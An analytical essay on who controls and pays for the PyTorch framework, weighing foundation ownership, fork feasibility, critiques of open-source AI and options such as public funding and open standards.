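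Training has been harder to move off Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had then tried to train a successor on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. GLM-Image was trained on Ascend chips, but training an image model is less demanding than training the largest language models. Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 with its own framework but still used Nvidia's GPUs.

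There is no reliable count of how much computing Chinese companies do with each framework. PaddlePaddle and MindSpore may well be more common in factories, banks and government offices than public model releases suggest. But Chinese labs whose models people use worldwide still usually publish them in PyTorch. Huawei has given MindSpore a set of commands that closely match PyTorch's, which makes switching easier for customers who already know PyTorch.

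This fits the incentives that export controls create. A Chinese company can lose access to Nvidia's next GPU, so a substitute for the chip and its kernels is valuable even if it's slower. If the foundation expelled Huawei, the company could still use PyTorch's existing code, but it would lose its vote and perhaps its engineers' standing as contributors, and it might have to maintain a fork. Huawei already has MindSpore, but persuading customers to rewrite their PyTorch programs would probably cost more than maintaining a fork.

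## Does open-source stewardship offset corporate control?

The Linux Foundation owns PyTorch's name and the Apache Software Foundation owns MXNet's, yet most AI researchers use PyTorch, while MXNet has shut down. The table compares the two with Google's JAX, the ONNX file format and Nvidia's CUDA.

| | PyTorch | JAX | MXNet | ONNX | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | BSD-3-Clause | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia's own, mostly closed |
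| Owner of the name | Linux Foundation | Google | Apache Software Foundation | Linux Foundation | Nvidia |
| Who merges changes | Maintainers at Meta, AMD and other companies | JAX's core team, led by Google | Nobody since 2023 | Maintainers at Microsoft and other companies | Nvidia |
| Who pays the engineers | Meta above all, then chip makers and others | Mainly Google | Mainly Amazon, until it withdrew | Microsoft, among others | Nvidia |
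| Chips that run it best | Nvidia's GPUs | Google's TPUs | Nvidia's GPUs | Depends on the program that runs the file | Nvidia's GPUs only |
| Who profits | Chip makers, clouds and Meta | Google | Amazon, for a while | Microsoft and chip makers | Nvidia |

Moving a project to a foundation changes who owns its name and can change who merges its code, but it does much less to change who pays the engineers. MXNet had the most independent rules of the five, and it closed because no company would pay enough people to maintain it. PyTorch still runs best on Nvidia's GPUs, though Nvidia never owned it.

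### The argument that open tools strengthen their sponsors

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, made the best-known case against treating openness as a cure for corporate power in AI. Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and West helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Applied to frameworks, their argument has four steps:

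1. The main frameworks are open, and anyone can build with them.
2. Their sponsors gain influence over standards, unpaid work from outsiders, and models that fit easily into their own products.
3. A few companies still control most of the computing power, data and means of reaching users.
4. Openness alone therefore doesn't reduce the concentration of power.

*Nature* published a later version in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which concludes that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". The 2023 draft takes no position on whether openness is good or bad in general. It calls openness necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field.

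### What an open framework saves a newcomer

Few people dispute that the frameworks are open. Widder and colleagues complain about misleading labels mainly on AI models, such as LLaMA 2, which Meta called open source although the Open Source Initiative disagreed. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) rates TensorFlow's licence as clear, like Linux's, and LLaMA's as unclear.

Newcomers save a lot of money because they don't have to build a framework. Around the time of the transfer, Meta had more than 170 people active on PyTorch in an average month. If each cost \$400,000 a year and spent half their time on PyTorch, Meta's share of the work alone would have cost \$34 million a year, about six times what DeepSeek reported spending on the final training run of its V3 model, not counting earlier research. A small lab that had to write its own framework first might never train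 a model.

However, Google and Microsoft get the same free software as the small lab, so PyTorch makes it cheaper to enter the industry but gives newcomers no advantage over established companies.

The licence also lets anyone who dislikes the sponsor's decisions fork the code. How much this protects users depends on whether a fork of PyTorch could survive.

### What a fork of PyTorch would need

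| Need | What PyTorch has | What a fork would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Specialists for more than 30 parts of the core code | Hire or persuade a few dozen of them |
| Testing machines | Tests worth more than \$1.5 million a month, paid for mostly by Meta and Amazon | Find about \$18 million a year, or test on fewer chips |
| Chip support | Backends from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple, Google, Amazon and Huawei | Persuade each company to support a second version |
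| Users | Transformers, vLLM and thousands of other projects built on it | Stay compatible with them, under a different name |

Even the official version of PyTorch doesn't have enough maintainers to cover every part. In June 2026, its maintainer list had only former maintainers for sparse matrices, Fourier transforms and Windows.

About 40 engineers made half of PyTorch's commits up to 2022. A fork that hired that many at \$500,000 each would spend \$20 million a year on pay, or \$38 million including the tests. AMD's data-centre business takes in more than \$38 million on an average day, so any large chip maker could afford a fork.

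A fork of PyTorch can copy the code, but chip support and users are harder to get. If the fork stays close enough to PyTorch to run everyone's models, its engineers have to merge each official release, and PyTorch's maintainers still make most of the decisions. If it diverges from PyTorch, other chip makers have to adapt their backends and users have to adapt their programs.

Even Huawei, which can't count on American suppliers, chose to write an add-on for the official PyTorch instead of a fork. According to Ascend's *torch_npu*, developers using version 2.5.1 or later don't need a separate line of code to load it. Nobody seems to have seriously tried to replace PyTorch with a fork.

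An unhappy company can also try to gain influence inside the project, which is much cheaper. PyTorch's rules for its build and testing system require a new maintainer to have made at least six commits to that part of the code, including one in the past six months. The current maintainers then vote on the candidate. A chip maker could have an engineer meet the commit requirement within a few months, though the maintainers might still refuse.

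### What happened to other forks

The closest parallel among frameworks is Theano, which the University of Montreal's AI lab developed before TensorFlow existed. When the lab announced in 2017 that it would stop developing it, the developers of PyMC, a library for Bayesian statistics, lost support for the software that did their calculations. They considered moving to TensorFlow, according to *PyMC*, a paper about the library. Instead, Theano's code continued in a fork called Aesara, which PyMC's team later forked as PyTensor.

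The programme of EuroSciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing in Python, shows that developers were still working on PyTensor eight years after the lab's announcement. But PyTensor serves a fairly small group of statisticians and did not have to compete with the original Theano, which was no longer being actively developed. The fork can also translate its programs into JAX or PyTorch, so it now benefits from the frameworks that displaced Theano.

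Companies have had more success with forks of other kinds of software. In 2021 Elastic restricted the licence of its search engine, Elasticsearch, and Amazon responded by forking it as OpenSearch. In *Forked Communities*, Walli, Foster and colleagues counted who added and deleted code before and after the fork. In the year before the licence change, 67 Elastic employees made more than 96% of the changes to Elasticsearch. In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees made more than 80%. In the year before OpenSearch moved to the Linux Foundation in 2024, Amazon's share was lower, but 40 of its employees still made more than 63% of the changes, while six outsiders made less than 13%.

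Foster (2024) compared OpenSearch with forks of the database Redis and Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud machines. All three forks had contributors from a wider range of employers than the originals, especially where a neutral foundation hosted the fork. The Redis fork, Valkey, started within about a week of Redis's licence change in March 2024, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis and Elastic have both since offered an open licence again, so forks can evidently put pressure on the original owner.

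Large companies paid for the successful forks of Elasticsearch and Redis, so these cases are more encouraging for Amazon or Google than for a start-up. Both programs run on ordinary processors, so the forks didn't need help from competing chip makers. A sudden licence change also gave everyone the same reason to leave at once. If PyTorch's maintainers instead took longer to review one company's changes, that company would probably have to fork the code alone.

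### Standards, free labour and easy integration

Widder and colleagues write that a sponsor's framework leads developers to build systems that, "Lego-like, snap into place with their own company systems". Zuckerberg himself has described this benefit to Meta. But Microsoft and OpenAI can use a new PyTorch model as easily as Meta can, so it isn't clear how much advantage Meta gains over its competitors.

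They also call frameworks "onramps to profitable compute offerings", with TensorFlow and Google's TPUs as their main example. But Google's other framework, JAX, kept many PyTorch users away from TPUs, and supporting PyTorch became more useful to Google than controlling its own framework.

The claim that sponsors benefit from "the free labor of open source contributors" is weak for PyTorch's own code, because Meta employees wrote most of it before the transfer and volunteers contributed only a small part. Widder and colleagues themselves note that three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta and the fourth used to. Their evidence shows that Meta both controlled PyTorch and paid for most of the work. Meta gets free labor mainly from outsiders who create models and methods with PyTorch. According to the draft, Meta can use these "in many cases without paying for or directly managing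 their development".

Influence over standards may matter more. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms such as PyTorch let their owners "shape default architectures, workflows, and benchmarks", and so influence which research people do. Widder and Osborne are among the 23 co-authors. The paper mainly reports on a workshop for which 75 people registered, about 15% of them from industry. Its passage on PyTorch is background and gives no example of such a default. The Linux Foundation owns PyTorch, which the passage doesn't mention, so any influence over defaults belongs mostly to the maintainers and their employers.

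PyTorch's developers have described a case that fits the claim. Researchers often invent new versions of attention for their language models. Until 2024, a researcher whose version didn't match an existing fast kernel usually had to accept slow code or write a new kernel, so some good ideas may have looked worse than they were. PyTorch's team then released FlexAttention, which generates fast kernels for many versions. The maintainers had the power to make some kinds of research easier than others, and in this case they used it to give researchers more choice.

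### What a foundation can and can't prevent

Supporters of foundations reply that neutral ownership makes it safer for other companies to invest. Outside contributors told Osborne and colleagues much the same. One, whose start-up had joined a fork after Hugging Face changed a licence without warning, said "this would never have happened at a foundation project". Another said that control by a single company drives other companies away "even if it's managed nicely". Yue and Nagle found that chip makers contributed more around the time of PyTorch's transfer, which supports this view, although most of the increase came before the public knew about the transfer.

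*Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), a study of licence changes in open-source data software, also finds that foundations protect projects against a sudden change of licence. A company that has handed a project's name to a foundation can't easily release a restricted version under that name.

The same study describes a limit to this protection. Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between programs in a data centre, belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation. The foundation's rules didn't prevent Buoyant, the company that employs all of Linkerd's maintainers, from ending free stable releases in February 2024. The source code stayed open, but users who wanted a ready-made stable version had to get Buoyant's commercial one.

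Meta couldn't easily do the same with PyTorch, because other companies also employ maintainers and could keep publishing releases. But Meta could still move its own engineers to other work, and the foundation couldn't stop it.

The board has also turned out less open than Meta suggested in 2022, when it promised that a diverse group would make decisions "in a transparent and open manner". Every other company Meta named for the board sold chips or cloud computing, and the charter makes board meetings private by default. Members also get some commercial benefits, which Osborne says include early access to new features.

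PyTorch's rules are fairly good, though, compared with those of similar organisations. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares its foundation with the one that hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI agents to other software. The protocol's foundation allows at most eight Platinum members and gives Silver members no board seats. The protocol's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and the community cannot remove them, whereas a supermajority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove its leader.

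Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Ordinary contributors to PyTorch have no such power, and its core maintainers choose new maintainers themselves.

### Rival chips and concentrated computing

An open framework lets competitors add support for their own chips. Widder and colleagues noted in their draft that OpenAI's Triton language worked only on Nvidia's GPUs. Triton now also works on AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips, and Google and Amazon released new PyTorch backends in October 2026. Nvidia has less control over the layer below PyTorch than it did in 2023.

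A company that wants to sell an AI chip almost has to add support for it to PyTorch. Mark Collier, the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, says in The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* that "nobody wants to ship a new GPU accelerator without support in PyTorch and vLLM".

PyTorch's automatic tests long covered only the main repository, so if a chip maker kept its backend in a separate one, a change to PyTorch could break that backend without anyone noticing. *Can PyTorch's Cross-Repository CI Relay Solve the Ecosystem's Hidden Integration Risks?*, a 2026 note by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a new system that passes test signals between repositories.

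Huawei helped start the foundation's working group on this problem. In the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, Huawei says its Ascend chips became "the first additional platform in PyTorch". According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups* page, the group wants chip makers to be able to check changes "without blocking" the main tests. A company would then find out sooner that a change had broken its backend, but couldn't necessarily stop the change.

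The companies that have added chips are mostly very large: AMD, Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, Intel and Meta. Openness has helped them compete with Nvidia, which may lower prices for everyone, but it hasn't spread computing power much more widely. An older example from Widder and colleagues fits this pattern. IBM, already an established company, invested \$1 billion in Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft, and Linux became a serious competitor to Microsoft.

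*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes companies that open a platform but keep control of "chokepoints" from which they can earn money. Google's chokepoint is the TPU, and Amazon's is the cloud that customers must rent to use Trainium.

An open framework helps even less with data and distribution. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, combined 498 datasets and filtered them by hand, work that PyTorch can't do. Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a chatbot that could run on a laptop, but took down their public version partly because of the cost. Widder and colleagues also cite an estimate that Microsoft would need \$4 billion of equipment to offer ChatGPT in its search engine. Running a model of that quality now costs far less, but a company with hundreds of millions of users still has a large advantage over one that has to find them.

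Widder and colleagues are therefore right that open frameworks alone don't remove the concentration of power. The *Nature* version goes further and says that companies often use talk of openness in ways that "exacerbate rather than reduce" it. This stronger claim is much less convincing for frameworks. Nvidia's licence for CUDA, a closed tool, forbids developers to run the toolkit's software on other companies' chips. If Meta had kept PyTorch closed on similar terms, AMD, Google and Amazon would have needed its permission to write their backends. A closed PyTorch that became equally popular would have given Meta far more influence than the open one does.

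### Limiting one employer's share

Some open-source projects limit how many leaders may work for the same company. Kubernetes allows at most two of the seven members of its steering committee to share an employer, and Python allows at most two of the five members of its council to do so.

A similar rule would be hard to apply to PyTorch's core maintainers. Suppose the limit were one-third and PyTorch wanted to keep all five of the Meta employees who held the role in August 2025. If $n$ is the size of the group, then

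$$\frac{5}{n} \le \frac{1}{3},$$

so the group would need at least 15 members instead of seven. The alternative would be to replace three people who know the code extremely well. A maintainer who changed jobs could also put a company over the limit overnight.

It would be easier to create an elected committee, limit how many seats one company can hold, and leave technical decisions to the maintainers, as Kubernetes does. But the committee couldn't make another company hire engineers, and Meta would still decide what its own staff worked on.

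According to Bucknall and colleagues, ten randomly selected contributors choose the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, each year. Large companies still have a lot of influence because they pay people to take part full-time. From 2010 to 2019, the most active 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the draft documents.

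### Paying maintainers with public money

Governments can change who pays the engineers by funding them directly. Smith and colleagues report that France funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a library for older statistical methods, through its 2021 national AI strategy. Scikit-learn has had more than 3.5 billion downloads. Smith and colleagues don't measure what the money achieved, but the case shows that a government can pay for widely used AI software without taking it over.

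PyTorch is much larger, and Meta's spending on it would be hard to match with public money. Ten publicly funded maintainers at \$300,000 each would cost \$3 million a year and equal only about 6% of the people Meta had active on PyTorch each month. They could do the most good in areas where companies have little reason to invest. For example, researchers who reconstruct MRI scans need Fourier transforms, which are probably not a priority for an advertising company like Meta. PyTorch would also have some experienced maintainers whose jobs didn't depend on Meta's or a chip maker's budget.

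### Publicly owned testing machines

The foundation moved PyTorch's testing system to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, but only Platinum and Gold members can join the working group in charge of it. A separate group, open to anyone with the right skills, is trying to run the tests on several clouds so that they depend less on a single provider.

A government could help without setting up anything new. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Cloud Credit Program* accepts money and cloud credits from organisations, and Amazon is listed as a contributor. At current costs, \$9 million a year would pay for half the tests. Operators of public supercomputers could also provide some computing time. Researchers have already used one for a much heavier workload, training BLOOM on Jean Zay, which the French government owns.

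PyTorch itself has a small precedent. For years, Oregon State University, a public university, hosted machines that tested PyTorch on IBM's Power processors. But in June 2026, PyTorch listed only a former maintainer for those processors. Test machines are of limited use if nobody is responsible for fixing the failures they find.

Participants in Smith and colleagues' workshop proposed going further, with public computing centres and "public option" AI systems. Common Wealth wants a public research institution for large collaborations. Unlike cheaper tests for PyTorch, either proposal could help researchers who can't afford to rent GPUs. But both would cost far more, and the machines would probably still contain chips from Nvidia or AMD.

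### Open standards below the framework

If every framework and chip used the same open standard, a chip maker could write one backend instead of several. Past attempts suggest that writing such a standard is much easier than getting people to use it. OpenCL, an open standard for programming GPUs, has existed since 2008 and works on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Most AI developers still chose CUDA, which had better libraries and was usually faster.

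Government support doesn't guarantee success either. In the 1980s the European Community, IBM and others backed a set of network standards called OSI as the alternative to TCP/IP, which the internet uses today. Bucknall and colleagues explain that OSI's committees tried to finish detailed specifications before anyone had working software, while the internet's engineers required working software from the start. By the early 1990s, many of OSI's designers were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

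StableHLO has a better chance because Google and Amazon already use it in their PyTorch backends. Google's maintainers had the final say over the format in 2024, but governments or large customers could press the company to hand it to a foundation. This would cost very little and would give Amazon and smaller chip makers more security. These companies would still have to write fast kernels for their own chips, which takes far more work than supporting the format.
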